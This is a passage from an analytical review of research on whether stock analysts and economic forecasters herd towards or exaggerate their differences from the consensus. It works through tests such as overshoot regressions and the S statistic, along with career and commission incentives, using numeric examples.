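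Clients did not seem to reward this stubbornness. Beshears and Milkman compared analysts' forecasts with *Institutional Investor*'s awards from 1998 to 2007. An average analyst with no previous award had a 4.0% chance of receiving one, compared with about 3.7% for an analyst who clung to failed views one standard deviation more often than average. Analysts who stuck with out-of-consensus views that had proved right were more likely to receive an award.

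In an experiment, Mercer, Thayer and a co-author tested more directly how investors judge bold forecasters. Investors found accurate analysts more credible and were more willing to rely on their future reports and to buy them. Boldness generally magnified both an analyst's gain from being right and the loss from being wrong.

Investors can reasonably judge analysts by how their bold forecasts turn out. Suppose half of analysts are skilled, and their bold forecasts are on the right side of the consensus 60% of the time, compared with 40% for other analysts. One success raises the probability that an analyst is skilled from 50% to 60%, and one failure lowers it to 40%. Investors learn little about an analyst from an accurate forecast that matched the consensus, because the other analysts were accurate too.

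Other evidence suggests that a failed bold forecast does little to harm a forecaster's reputation. Beshears and Milkman cite an experiment by McKenzie and Amin (2002) in which people sometimes judged forecasters who made extreme predictions to be more competent, even when the predictions were wrong. The awards data fit Mercer and Thayer's result better, although the effect there was small.

### Following analysts who know more

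Herding can make an analyst's forecasts more accurate if the other analysts are better informed. *Balancing Act*, by Peyravan, Rountree and Sivaramakrishnan, studies a situation in which analysts can tell which of their competitors know more. When several banks lend to a company together in a syndicated loan, the company has to give them private financial information. Analysts who work for those banks tend to forecast the company's earnings more accurately afterwards, even though rules should prevent the banks' lending staff from sharing the information with them.

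Peyravan and colleagues used forecasts from 2000 to 2020 to compare these affiliated analysts with unaffiliated ones, whose employers weren't part of the loan. After a loan, unaffiliated analysts were more likely to herd towards the affiliated ones. Herding made their forecasts more accurate, but share prices reacted to them less. For example, if an affiliated analyst raises a forecast to $1.20 on Monday and the share price rises, an unaffiliated analyst who follows with $1.19 on Wednesday will probably be close to actual earnings but will tell investors nothing new.

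Herding also seems to have saved the analysts time. Unaffiliated analysts who herded improved their forecasts for the other companies they covered, compared with those who did not. Analysts who did not herd searched the SEC's online database of company filings more. The herding faded after the first year, although affiliated analysts stayed more accurate for at least three years.

Peyravan and colleagues repeated the test with false loan dates set two years before the real ones and found no significant change in herding or searches. This makes it more likely that the loans caused the changes found with the real dates. Their evidence is therefore stronger than a simple comparison of herding and bold analysts, but it applies only where analysts know whom to follow.

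This result is compatible with Clement and Tse's because the two studies define herding differently. Suppose an unaffiliated analyst's old forecast is $1.00, the consensus is $1.10 and the affiliated analyst forecasts $1.20. Moving to $1.19 is herding towards the affiliated analyst, but it is bold by Clement and Tse's rule because it goes past the consensus. *Local versus foreign analysts forecast accuracy* (Choi et al., 2021) cites several other studies in which herding improved forecasts.

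A less accurate forecast can still make the consensus more accurate. Suppose two forecasts are both 4 cents too high. Adding a third that is also 4 cents too high leaves the consensus 4 cents too high, but adding one that is 6 cents too low brings it within 1 cent of actual earnings. Drake and colleagues found that adding a forecast of any of their five types improved the consensus, but an Independent forecast, which hardly follows public signals, improved it four times as much as a Quant forecast. For the median company, adding a forecast of a type the consensus lacked improved accuracy by 44% more than adding one of a type it already included.

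### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

A fair test of whether bold forecasts are more accurate would compare forecasts of the same company's earnings for the same period. Otherwise, it might only show that some companies are harder to forecast.

The forecasts being compared should also be made at about the same time, after the same news. Suppose analysts miss by an average of 10 cents three months before the earnings report and 4 cents in the last weeks. If 60% of bold forecasts and 40% of herding forecasts are made in the last weeks, the average miss is 6.4 cents for bold forecasts and 7.6 cents for herding ones. Bold forecasts then seem 16% more accurate, even though the two kinds are equally accurate at any given time.

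To judge improvement, researchers would need to compare analysts whose old forecasts were equally wrong. Analyst C could improve by 14 cents only because the old forecast was 22 cents too low. An analyst who has not revised for months can easily improve a lot by catching up with public news.

To judge a forecast's effect on share prices, researchers would measure the price change immediately around it and exclude forecasts issued at the same time as other news. They would also follow the price afterwards, because *Bold Stock Recommendations* shows that some initial reactions reverse.

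Better analysts may be bold more often, so it also helps to compare the same analyst's bold and herding forecasts, as Lv did for the value of reports. But analysts choose when to be bold, and they may do so when they have unusually good information or when they feel unusually confident. According to Michel and Pandes, Hilary and Menzly (2006) found that after a few accurate forecasts, analysts moved further from the consensus and were less accurate than their skill would predict.

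For this reason, even comparing one analyst's own forecasts would not show whether that analyst should be bolder. Suppose an analyst has a good private signal about one company and makes a bold forecast with a typical error of 4 cents. For another company, the analyst has no private information and copies the consensus, with a typical error of 5.8 cents. The bold forecast is more accurate, but making the second forecast bold by randomly adding or subtracting 5 cents would raise its typical error to 7.6 cents.

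## Do analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus or hide them?

Analysts herd if they move too little from the consensus given their private evidence, and anti-herd if they move too far. Researchers cannot tell from Clement and Tse's labels whether analysts herd or anti-herd, because only the analysts saw that evidence.

### Agreement among analysts who are all wrong

*Experts' earning forecasts*, by Guedj and Bouchaud, argues that if analysts worked independently, their forecasts should differ from each other about as much as they differ from actual earnings. For US, European, British and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004, Guedj and Bouchaud divided the typical forecast error by the typical dispersion of the forecasts and called the result the herding ratio. It was about 7 for companies in the European Union, 10 for large US companies in the S&P index, 20 for British and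 Japanese companies, and 40 for all US companies. They concluded that only copying could explain why analysts agreed so closely on numbers that were so far off.

Guedj and Bouchaud rejected the explanation that analysts agree because they have read the same accounts and heard the same managers. They argued that the analysts' errors were so large that the information must have been too ambiguous to lead everyone to the same number.

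But clear information can still lead to wrong forecasts. Suppose 20 analysts forecast between $1.98 and $2.02, and then a fire closes the company's main factory and it earns $1.50. The analysts agreed because everything they could see pointed to $2.00. Guedj and Bouchaud also squared the errors before averaging them, so a few such disasters would raise their ratio a lot.

The herding ratio can be high even without disasters. If analysts start from the same consensus and give their private signals the efficient weight h, the typical dispersion of their forecasts is h times the typical signal error, and the typical forecast error is √h times the typical signal error. The herding ratio is then 1/√h, which is 2 when h is 0.25, as in the example used so far, and 10 when h is 0.01. Analysts with little private information should agree closely and make similar errors. If the efficient weight were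 0.01 and they used 0.02, they would be exaggerating their differences from the consensus, but the ratio would still be about 5.

Guedj and Bouchaud speculated that the ratio was lowest in the European Union because analysts from different countries were less likely to copy each other. These analysts may also know different things, which would lower the ratio. The ratio therefore measures clustering, which is weak evidence of herding.

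### Does the distance from the consensus predict the error?

Chen and Jiang instead tested whether a forecast's deviation from the consensus predicts its overshoot. The deviation of an analyst who gives the private signal y a weight of k is k(y − c), while the best forecast deviates by h(y − c). The difference between them is the

expected overshoot = (k − h)(y − c)

Dividing this by the deviation gives the slope of a regression of one on the other:

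slope = (k − h)/k = 1 − h/k

The slope is zero if the analyst uses the efficient weight, positive if the analyst exaggerates, and negative if the analyst herds. The table shows this for the analyst whose signal is $1.20, with a consensus of $1.00 and an efficient weight of 0.25.

| Weight on the signal (k) | Forecast | Deviation | Expected overshoot | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | $1.025 | 2.5 cents | −2.5 cents | −1 |
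| 0.25 | $1.05 | 5 cents | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $1.10 | 10 cents | +5 cents | 0.5 |
| 1 | $1.20 | 20 cents | +15 cents | 0.75 |

With a weight of 0.5, the formula gives a slope of 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which matches an overshoot of 5 cents on a deviation of 10 cents. The slope depends only on the ratio of h to k, so skill does not distort it as it distorts the distance from the consensus. Analysts who cluster because they have little private information also have a slope of zero if they use that information efficiently.

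### Counting instead of measuring

A few very large errors can dominate a regression, as Abarbanell and Lehavy showed. Chen and Jiang therefore also counted how often a forecast was above the consensus and too high, or below the consensus and too low. With efficient weights and errors that follow a bell curve, this happens half the time, because earnings are equally likely to fall on either side of the best forecast. In the example, averaged over signals of every size, it happens 67% of the time when the analyst doubles the efficient weight and 41% when the analyst halves it.

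An event that affects all the forecasts can distort this count. Suppose analysts use the efficient weight and an unforeseen recession takes 5 cents off earnings. Then 84% of the forecasts above the consensus are too high, but only 16% of those below it are too low. If 60% of forecasts are below the consensus, only 43% of all forecasts miss in the same direction as they deviate from the consensus, which looks like herding.

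Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, solved this problem by calculating the two percentages separately and giving each the same importance:

S = ½ × (share of forecasts above the consensus that were too high + share of forecasts below it that were too low)

S is 0.5 for analysts who don't distort their forecasts, higher for those who anti-herd and lower for those who herd. The recession raises one share and lowers the other by the same amount, so S is still 0.5 for analysts who don't distort their forecasts.

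| Weight on the signal | S without a recession | Above the consensus and too high, in a recession | Below the consensus and too low, in a recession | S in a recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (herding) | 0.41 | 78% | 11% | 0.44 |
| 0.25 (efficient) | 0.50 | 84% | 16% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (anti-herding) | 0.67 | 92% | 30% | 0.61 |

The recession pulls S towards 0.5 for analysts who misweight their information, so the test may not detect mild herding or exaggeration, but it does not show one as the other. General optimism cancels in the same way, as does a mismatch between the earnings analysts were forecasting and those in the researcher's database, if it makes forecasts look too high on both sides of the consensus.

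### What stock analysts' forecasts show

Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd. Their forecasts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information.

Chen and Jiang used 1,367,599 forecasts of quarterly earnings from 1985 to 2001, made by 5,306 analysts for 3,195 US companies. The data came from Zacks, a competitor of I/B/E/S, and excluded the smallest companies and those with very low share prices. The regressions gave each company its own intercept to account for any constant optimism about it. To avoid counting one recession as thousands of separate mistakes, Chen and Jiang treated all forecasts for the same industry and quarter as related, which left about 4,500 groups.

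| | All forecasts | Above the consensus | Below the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, in dollars per share | +0.19 | +0.75 | −0.14 |
| Weight this implies, as a multiple of the efficient weight | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Slope, as a percentage of the share price | −0.17 | +0.95 | −0.59 |
| Forecasts that erred on the side of their deviation | 50.6% | 67.4% | 41.2% |

On average, analysts gave private information about 1.2 times the efficient weight, but this average combines very different behaviour above and below the consensus. Analysts seemed to exaggerate their differences from the consensus when they were above it and understate them when they were below it, which Chen and Jiang call optimistic weighting. Chen and Jiang describe the slope of 0.75 as overweighting by 75%, but by their own formula it means four times the efficient weight, like the analyst in the example who ignored the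 consensus.

The overshoot forms a V when plotted against the forecast's deviation from the consensus. The average intercept was 12.8 cents on both sides, so a forecast at the consensus was about 12.8 cents too high. A forecast 10 cents above the consensus was about 20.3 cents too high, and one 10 cents below it was about 14.2 cents too high. Analysts who forecast below the consensus were therefore still too optimistic on average.

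The average slope is less reliable than the V. It changed from +0.19 to −0.17 when Chen and Jiang divided the forecasts by the share price, which gives more weight to companies with low-priced shares. Chen and Jiang suggest that analysts exaggerate more about companies with high share prices.

Chen and Jiang's counts also give a rough value for S. It is the average of 67.4% and 41.2%, or about 0.54, which indicates mild anti-herding. The plain count of 50.6% is lower because nearly two thirds of the forecasts were below the consensus. In the example, an analyst who gave the signal about 1.24 times the efficient weight would produce an S of 0.54. The slope of 0.19 implies a similar multiple, 1.23.

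### Is the V really about weighting?

The counts above also mean that analysts were usually too optimistic, whether they forecast above or below the consensus. Forecasts above it were too high 67.4% of the time. Forecasts below it were too low 41.2% of the time, so nearly all of the remaining 58.8% were too high.

Chen and Jiang argue that optimism alone cannot explain their results, because constant optimism would change the intercept but not the slope. They also point out that large deviations above the consensus were more common than large deviations below it, whereas constant optimism would shift all deviations equally. The "walk down" is another possible cause, since analysts who keep cutting their forecasts can be below the consensus and still too high. Leaving out the analysts who almost always cut their forecasts for a company moved the slope for forecasts below the consensus from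 −0.14 to −0.087, which was still clearly negative.

These checks do not rule out optimism that fades as the earnings report approaches. Suppose early forecasts are typically 10 cents above or below the consensus and 15 cents above actual earnings, while late forecasts are typically 2 cents above or below the consensus and 3 cents above actual earnings. Pooling them produces a V, with a slope of 1.5 above the consensus and −1.5 below it, even if every analyst gives private information the efficient weight. Adding an intercept for each company does not remove this effect, because a company's intercept is the same for early and late forecasts.

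The timing in the real data fits this explanation. Among forecasts made two years before the report, about 80% of those above the consensus were too high and only about 25% of those below it were too low. Both figures moved steadily toward 50% and were about there by the last month. Chen and Jiang conclude that analysts weight information almost efficiently just before the report. But the average of 80% and 25% is 52.5%, so S was close to 0.5 even two years ahead, and fading optimism could explain most of the change over time.

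If optimism grows with distance from the consensus and adds equally to both sides of the V, averaging the slopes of +0.75 and −0.14 removes it. The average is about +0.31, which means that analysts give private information, good or bad, about 1.4 times the efficient weight. The evidence that analysts hide bad news is therefore weaker than the evidence that they exaggerate overall. Analysts could also cut their forecasts too little after bad public news, as Easterwood and Nutt found. Their forecasts could then be below an out-of-date consensus but still too high, even if they had no private information to hide.

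### Evidence of herding from brokerage mergers

Kim, Kim and Shim (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* by studying what happened after mergers between brokerage firms, which can reduce the number of analysts who cover a company for reasons unrelated to its earnings.

Their test comes from a model in Kim and Shim (2019), *Forecast Dispersion in Finite-Player Forecasting Games*. Each analyst wants an accurate forecast but also cares about its distance from the average, which includes the analyst's own forecast. When two analysts cover a company, each forecast makes up half of the average and pulls the average toward itself. When 20 do, each forecast barely moves the average, so an analyst who dislikes standing out has to move much closer to the others.

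To see the effect in a simplified version, suppose the old forecast and each analyst's private signal both have a typical error of 10 cents. Analysts have the same payoff as in Banerjee and colleagues' model, where ρ measures how much they dislike standing out. A negative ρ means they enjoy it.

| Analysts covering the company | Dispersion if they dislike standing out (ρ = 2) | Dispersion if they care only about accuracy (ρ = 0) | Dispersion if they enjoy standing out (ρ = −0.5) |
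|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 cents | 5.0 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 5 | 3.0 cents | 5.0 cents | 6.0 cents |
| 20 | 2.6 cents | 5.0 cents | 6.5 cents |

If dispersion falls as the number of analysts rises, the model implies that analysts have an incentive to herd. Kim and colleagues found strong evidence of this pattern in I/B/E/S forecasts. It held at different forecast horizons and was stronger for companies that few analysts had covered before the merger. The simplified version of the model predicts this difference, since going from five analysts to two changes dispersion more than going from 20 to five.

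Mergers are useful because they change coverage for reasons that have little to do with the company. If researchers compared companies with many and few analysts, they would also be comparing large companies with small ones. But a merger also leaves fewer forecasts to average, which makes the consensus less precise, so the remaining analysts should give more weight to their own signals. If the typical error of the consensus rises from 5.8 to 6.5 cents, for example, the efficient weight on a signal with a typical error of 10 cents rises from 0.25 to about 0.30, and the dispersion of forecasts increases from 2.5 to 3.0 cents. Analysts who care only about accuracy would therefore produce the same pattern as those who dislike standing out.

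Another difference is that the overshoot tests capture the combined effect of incentives and overconfidence, while the merger study is meant to isolate the incentives. An analyst may dislike standing out and still end up too far from the consensus because of overconfidence, as in Banerjee and colleagues' model. Analysts do move towards each other's forecasts, but *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?* found no support for the idea that career concerns make them herd or anti-herd.

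### Herding and anti-herding by the same forecasters

The evidence on economic forecasters is even more mixed. *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) lists 20 earlier studies. Seven found herding, ten found anti-herding or deliberately extreme forecasts, two found both and one found neither. The studies covered different countries and variables and used different tests.

Clements applied several tests to the forecasters of US inflation and growth in the Philadelphia survey. An overshoot test like Chen and Jiang's showed statistically significant anti-herding for about half of the inflation forecasters and a third of the growth forecasters. S was above 0.5 for more than 80% of the inflation forecasters and a slightly smaller share of the growth forecasters.

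In a revision test, forecasters seem to be herding if those above the consensus lower their next forecast and those below it raise theirs. About 60% of the inflation forecasters showed this pattern to a statistically significant degree, and almost none moved in the opposite direction. Many of the same people therefore appeared to hide their differences from the consensus by this test and to exaggerate them by the other.

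Clements attributes this contradiction to noise in the forecasts. Suppose the evidence points to growth of 2.0%, which is also the consensus, but a forecaster who pays no attention to the consensus is in a cheerful mood and reports 2.3%. Growth then comes in at about 2.0%, so the forecast was too high as well as above the consensus, and the overshoot test indicates anti-herding. By the next survey the mood has passed and the forecaster returns to 2.0%, so the revision test indicates herding.

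Besides moods and typing errors, Clements counts other differences between forecasters as noise. Forecasters may use different models or have different views about the economy's normal growth rate, and some may deliberately forecast high because they think forecasting too low is worse. Clements shows that all of these can produce the same false results.

Slow updating can also look like anti-herding or herding. Suppose good news justifies raising a growth forecast from 2.0% to 2.4%. Most forecasters update at once, but one is busy and submits the old number. That forecast is too low and below the consensus, which looks like anti-herding. When the forecaster catches up, the revision moves towards the consensus, which looks like herding. The same happens when forecasters have imprecise information about the current economy and don't use the consensus to improve it. They rely too much on their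 own information, but not because they want to stand out.

Clements also used a test that noise does not distort, adapted from Gallo, Granger and Jeon. It predicts how far a forecaster will be from the earlier consensus, using the forecaster's previous distance from it and the level of the consensus. If forecasters don't herd, the level should make no difference once the previous distance is in the equation. The level mattered for relatively few forecasters, so Clements concluded that there was little evidence of either herding or anti-herding.

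Exchange-rate forecasts give similar results. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper from June 2026, Allayioti and Garratt examined monthly forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar from 1995 to 2024. The average currency had 40 to 50 forecasters, and S was above 0.5 for about 77% of them. The next table gives the average share of forecasters with statistically significant herding or anti-herding in each regression.

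| Test | Herding | Anti-herding | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the deviation predict the overshoot? | 2% | 50% | 49% |
| Does the deviation from the current consensus predict the next revision? | 88% | under 1% | 12% |
| Does the deviation from an earlier consensus predict the next revision? | 46% | 2% | 53% |

The percentages are averages of the results Allayioti and Garratt report for each currency and horizon. Their text gives 31% for anti-herding and 18% for herding in the overshoot test, but these figures do not match those results.

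Using an earlier consensus, which forecasters could have known when they made their forecasts, cut the apparent herding by almost half. In a survey, forecasters answer at about the same time and can't see one another's answers. A forecaster with an unusually optimistic private signal will be above the average without knowing it, and will probably revise down as more information arrives. Comparing that forecast with the average of the same survey makes ordinary learning look like herding. Chen and Jiang's consensus avoids this problem because it includes only earlier forecasts.

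Noise is a plausible explanation for the exchange-rate results because these forecasters had little useful information to exaggerate. At one and three months ahead, nearly all of them were less accurate than a forecast of no change. Private information that is nearly worthless should get almost no weight, so forecasters who rely on it will overshoot even if they are sincere. Allayioti and Garratt attribute the differences among forecasters mainly to noise and differing views, although they think some forecasters may deliberately stand out.

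### Could noise explain the stock analysts' results?

Neither overshoot test can distinguish noise in a forecast from deliberate exaggeration. S cancels anything that shifts all forecasts in the same direction, but noise shifts each forecast separately, away from the consensus as often as towards it. Forecasts that noise has raised are more likely to be above the consensus and more likely to be too high.

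In the example, an analyst who uses the efficient weight of 0.25 is typically 2.9 cents from the consensus, which is a variance of 8.3. If noise with a variance of N is added to the forecast, the slope becomes

N/(8.3 + N)

Noise with a typical size of 1.4 cents has a variance of about 2, which gives a slope of 0.19, the same as Chen and Jiang's estimate for all forecasts. It would also raise S to about 0.54, which matches their counts. This noise is small compared with the forecast's typical error of 5 cents, and rounding, spreadsheet mistakes and differences in judgement could plausibly cause it.

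Noise fits other parts of the evidence less well. It pushes forecasts up as often as down, so on its own it would produce the same positive slope on both sides of the consensus rather than a V. If it stayed at 1.4 cents, it should also distort late forecasts the most, because analysts are then closer to the consensus and noise would make up more of each deviation. Chen and Jiang found the opposite, with forecasts in the last month almost equally likely to err on either side. Noise could explain this only if it shrank faster than the deviations as the earnings report approached, perhaps because analysts check their numbers more carefully when clients are about to compare them with the result.

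Slow updating is also less of a problem for stock analysts than for economists in a survey. An economist who hasn't looked at the news still has to submit a number every quarter, whereas a stock analyst with nothing to add doesn't need to publish. Chen and Jiang tested each forecast when the analyst issued it, so a slow analyst entered their data only after deciding on a number. Some disagreements with the consensus are probably lasting opinions, as Taipliadis's results suggested. An analyst might hold such an opinion out of overconfidence or publish it to attract attention, and the overshoot tests give the same result either way.

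## Do forecasts far from the consensus come from knowledge, overconfidence or incentives?

The overshoot tests cannot separate the possible motives, so researchers look at which analysts exaggerate, about which companies and when. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

### Knowledge and confidence

The simplest explanation for a forecast far from the consensus is that the analyst knows something others don't. If that were the only reason, distance from the consensus would rise with skill and would not predict errors. Chen and Jiang found that more skilled analysts did make forecasts further from the consensus, but the correlation was only 0.18, and distance did predict errors.

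Past success could make analysts overconfident. Psychologists have found that people tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on circumstances, so a run of accurate forecasts could lead an analyst to overrate the next signal. This kind of exaggeration should grow after good results and not depend on what the analyst gains by standing out.

### Reputation can favour a dull forecast

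Analysts also care what clients and employers think of their information, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) explains why this can pull forecasts towards the consensus. Take the analyst from the earlier examples, with a signal of $1.20, a consensus of $1.00 and an efficient weight of 0.25, and suppose clients assume that analysts publish their honest best estimates. If the analyst publishes $1.05, clients can work back to the signal of $1.20 and later compare it with actual earnings. The analyst expects earnings of $1.05, so the signal will probably look about 15 cents off. If the analyst instead publishes $1.0125, clients will infer a signal of $1.05, which matches the earnings the analyst expects and so makes the analyst's information look better than it is.

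Clients who understand this will stop taking the numbers at face value. In the model, analysts can then credibly communicate whether their signal is above or below the consensus, but not by how much.

Earlier theories make a similar prediction for different reasons. In a model by Scharfstein and Stein (1990), well-informed people tend to receive the same information, so disagreeing with the others makes someone look badly informed. In Trueman's (1994) model, analysts with weak information stay close to what everybody already expects.

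Concern for reputation can also lead analysts to exaggerate how far they are from the consensus, because abler analysts are further from it on average. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) shows that people who know nothing about their own ability herd, while those who know enough about it anti-herd, meaning they exaggerate their differences from others. Analysts presumably learn how good they are as they work, so beginners should herd and established analysts should exaggerate.

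### A contest in which only the best forecaster is noticed

Marinovic and colleagues also describe a contest in which the most accurate forecaster gets nearly all the attention. Suppose six analysts follow a company, and those who forecast its earnings exactly share a $100,000 prize. One analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that earnings will be $1.00, a 30% chance of $1.10 and a 20% chance of $1.20. She expects four of the others to forecast $1.00 and the fifth $1.10.

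| Forecast | Chance of being right | Analysts sharing the prize | Expected prize | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50% | 5 | $10,000 | 10.5 cents |
| $1.10 | 30% | 2 | $15,000 | 8.4 cents |
| $1.20 | 20% | 1 | $20,000 | 15.2 cents |

The $1.20 forecast is the least likely to be right and has the largest typical error, but it has the highest expected prize because the analyst would not have to share the prize. The most accurate forecast would be $1.07, the average of the possible outcomes.

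If everyone reasoned this way, $1.20 would become crowded too. With a very large number of forecasters, the payoff in the model is

chance that earnings equal the forecast / share of rivals who would also have chosen that forecast

When errors follow bell curves, all forecasters end up giving their signals the same weight, k, which satisfies

(1 − h)k² + hk − h = 0

where h is the efficient weight. If h is 0.25, k is about 0.43, so the analyst with the signal of $1.20 publishes $1.09 instead of $1.05. The typical error rises from 5.0 to 5.4 cents. Moving even further out would reduce the chance of being right by more than it thinned out the competition.

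The contest alone would therefore make analysts use about 1.7 times the efficient weight, while Chen and Jiang's estimates imply 1.2 to 1.4 times. A concern for reputation could account for the difference. Marinovic and colleagues model both motives together and find that forecasts are honest only if the two balance exactly.

### When the better-informed analyst holds back

*Under-Weighting of Private Information by Top Analysts*, by Aharoni, Einhorn and Zeng, shows that strong analysts can stay close to the consensus while weak ones move away from it, the opposite of what theorists usually expect. In the paper's model, two analysts publish forecasts at the same time, and the one closer to actual earnings wins. Each may or may not have private information, and neither knows whether the other does.

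Suppose earnings are equally likely to be anywhere between $0.60 and $1.60 after good news, and anywhere between $0.40 and $1.40 after bad news. An honest analyst should forecast $1.10 if they know the news is good and $1.00 if they don't know the news.

Against an uninformed rival, the forecast of $1.10 wins if earnings are above $1.05, which has a 55% chance. A forecast of $1.02 wins if earnings are above $1.01, which has a 59% chance. The informed analyst therefore does better against an uninformed rival by forecasting just above it.

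If the rival is informed too, both may publish $1.02 and tie. Either could instead win about 58% of the time by publishing slightly more, and an analyst who didn't mind risk would do so, so the result requires analysts to dislike risk. The table gives the forecasts that can occur in equilibrium after good news if analysts value a guaranteed tie as much as a 58% chance of winning.

| Chance that the rival is informed | Informed analyst's forecast |
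|---|---|
| 20% | $1.02 to $1.07 |
| 50% | $1.02 to $1.18 |
| 90% | $1.15 to $1.18 |

The informed analyst always understates the news when the rival is probably uninformed, but exaggerates it when the rival is probably informed. Exaggerating deters an uninformed analyst from guessing the news and publishing the same forecast as an informed one, because a wrong guess hurts the analyst more when the forecast is more extreme.

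A forecast close to the consensus could therefore come from someone with valuable information that nobody else has. The model has only two analysts, though, and they care only about beating each other. Analysts who follow a large company have many competitors, so the contest for first place may describe their situation better.

### Trading commissions and company managers

Analysts can profit from exaggeration even if nobody ranks them. Earlier studies found that forecasts further from the consensus moved prices and trading volume more, and Chen and Jiang cite press reports that many firms, including independent research firms, tied analysts' pay to trading commissions. If analysts exaggerate to generate commissions, they should exaggerate more about heavily traded shares. They should also exaggerate good news more than bad, because any client can buy a share but few can profit when its price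 falls.

Trying to please company managers should also produce a lopsided pattern. Analysts who want to win investment-banking business for their employers, or to keep managers talking to them, would be expected to exaggerate good news and hide bad news. In 2002 the *Washington Post* quoted a research official at Credit Suisse First Boston as having said, "I will NOT lower numbers on AOL, even though they can't make them." The official argued that investors gain nothing if an analyst irritates a company so much that it stops talking to them.

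### Who exaggerates?

Chen and Jiang tested several of these predictions. They measured ability in a way that does not depend on how much an analyst exaggerates. Each forecast scores +1 if it would have moved the consensus towards actual earnings and −1 if it would have moved it away, and an analyst's ability for a company is the average score. An analyst with a signal of $1.20 forecasts above the consensus of $1.00 whether the weight on that signal is 0.1 or 1, so the weight doesn't affect the score. The average score was 0.25, so about 62% of forecasts were on the right side of the consensus. In the model, this corresponds to an efficient weight of only about 0.14.

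They measured an analyst's track record the same way, but only from results already known when the analyst made the forecast. The table shows how much each factor changes the slope from regressing the overshoot on the deviation. A positive number means more exaggeration.

| Comparison | Forecasts above the consensus | Forecasts below the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| High ability (75th percentile) against low (25th) | −0.79 | −0.64 |
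| Good track record (75th percentile) against poor (25th), same ability | +0.51 | +0.30 |
| $1 billion more daily trading in the share | +0.73 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| 100 more earlier forecasts by the analyst | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.19 |
| Employer underwrites the company's securities in the next two years | +1.68 | +0.11 (not significant) |

Chen and Jiang consider the first two rows the best evidence for strategy. They argue that overconfident analysts judge themselves by their track records and do not know their true ability, so among those with equal records, ability should not affect their behavior. Among analysts who know their ability, the more able expect long careers and protect their reputations, while the less able take bigger risks in the hope of being right.

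But analysts who don't know their ability would also produce the pattern in the first row, even without behaving strategically. Suppose two analysts have the same record, so both believe the right weight on their signals is 0.25. The right weight is actually 0.15 for one and 0.35 for the other. The less able analyst exaggerates, with a slope of 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4, and the more able one holds back, with a slope of −0.4.

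Luck adds to the problem because Chen and Jiang use the same earnings reports to measure both ability and exaggeration. If an analyst forecasts $1.05 against a consensus of $1.00 and the company earns $1.12, the forecast counts as a sign of ability and, because it was too low, of restraint. If the company earns $0.94, it counts as a sign of low ability and exaggeration. In the running example, luck alone would produce a coefficient on ability of about −0.9 even if all analysts were equally able and always used the efficient weight. Chen and Jiang found −1.45 above the consensus and −1.17 below it.

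Luck can also explain the sign in the second row. Among analysts with the same career-long ability score, those who did better early must have done worse later. Suppose two analysts are each on the right side in six of ten forecasts, but one gets all of the first five right and the other gets three of them right. The first analyst is right in only one of the last five, and so will seem to have started exaggerating after a good run.

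Two of Chen and Jiang's other results are less vulnerable to this. When they left ability out, analysts with better track records exaggerated less. *Institutional Investor*'s all-stars also exaggerated less than other analysts. Both findings are evidence against the idea that successful analysts are the most overconfident, although they could also mean that good analysts' forecasts contain less noise. They don't rule out short periods of overconfidence, which Hilary and Menzly found after analysts had made a few accurate forecasts.

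The effect of trading volume fits the commission explanation because it appears only for good news. But $1 billion a day is a very large volume for this sample, in which 99% of forecasts were for shares that traded less than $582 million a day. The slope differs by only about 0.01 between a share at the 25th percentile of volume, which trades $1.7 million a day, and one at the 75th, which trades $19.1 million. Commissions may therefore matter for the most heavily traded shares, but they can't explain much of the exaggeration in forecasts for the rest.

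The underwriting result is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Analysts exaggerated good news much more than others if their employer was about to underwrite the company's securities, but no more than others if it had recently done so. They might have been trying to win the business, or the company might have chosen a bank whose analyst was sincerely enthusiastic. Chen and Jiang tried to separate these explanations by predicting future deals from characteristics such as the bank's size and its past underwriting. The effect remained but was only marginally significant, and they advise against relying on it.

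The effect was also too large to come from weighting alone. In their model, the slope stays below 1 even for an analyst who ignores the consensus, but it was well above 1 for analysts whose employers were about to win a deal. These analysts' forecasts probably also contained optimism that grew with distance from the consensus.

More experienced analysts seemed to hide bad news more than less experienced ones did. Chen and Jiang suggest that analysts with established reputations can risk pleasing managers because mistakes hurt them less than they hurt beginners. They also found that analysts who had been too optimistic about a company tended to remain so. Chen and Jiang would expect this if the optimism was deliberate, but also if analysts never learned from their mistakes.

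### Who loses a job?

Chen and Jiang assumed that mistakes hurt inexperienced analysts more than experienced ones, and Hong and colleagues had evidence for this. In Hong and colleagues' study, inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even when accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often than experienced ones.

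The job losses are good evidence that beginners have a reason to herd. Staying close to the consensus is weaker evidence that they do herd, because beginners probably also have less private information, which would keep their forecasts near the consensus anyway. Beginners may also publish late and revise often because it is a sensible way to learn from others. Firms may dismiss bold beginners because they consider them reckless, and if so, they are judging skill, not punishing disagreement.

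Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage house. But among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus also did better. Careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism when the analyst's employer had underwritten the company's shares, and during the stock-market boom of the late 1990s. Firms therefore seem to have rewarded forecasts above the consensus rather than any forecast far from it. This fits the exaggeration of good news better than it fits a contest, in which a forecast far below the others would stand out just as well.

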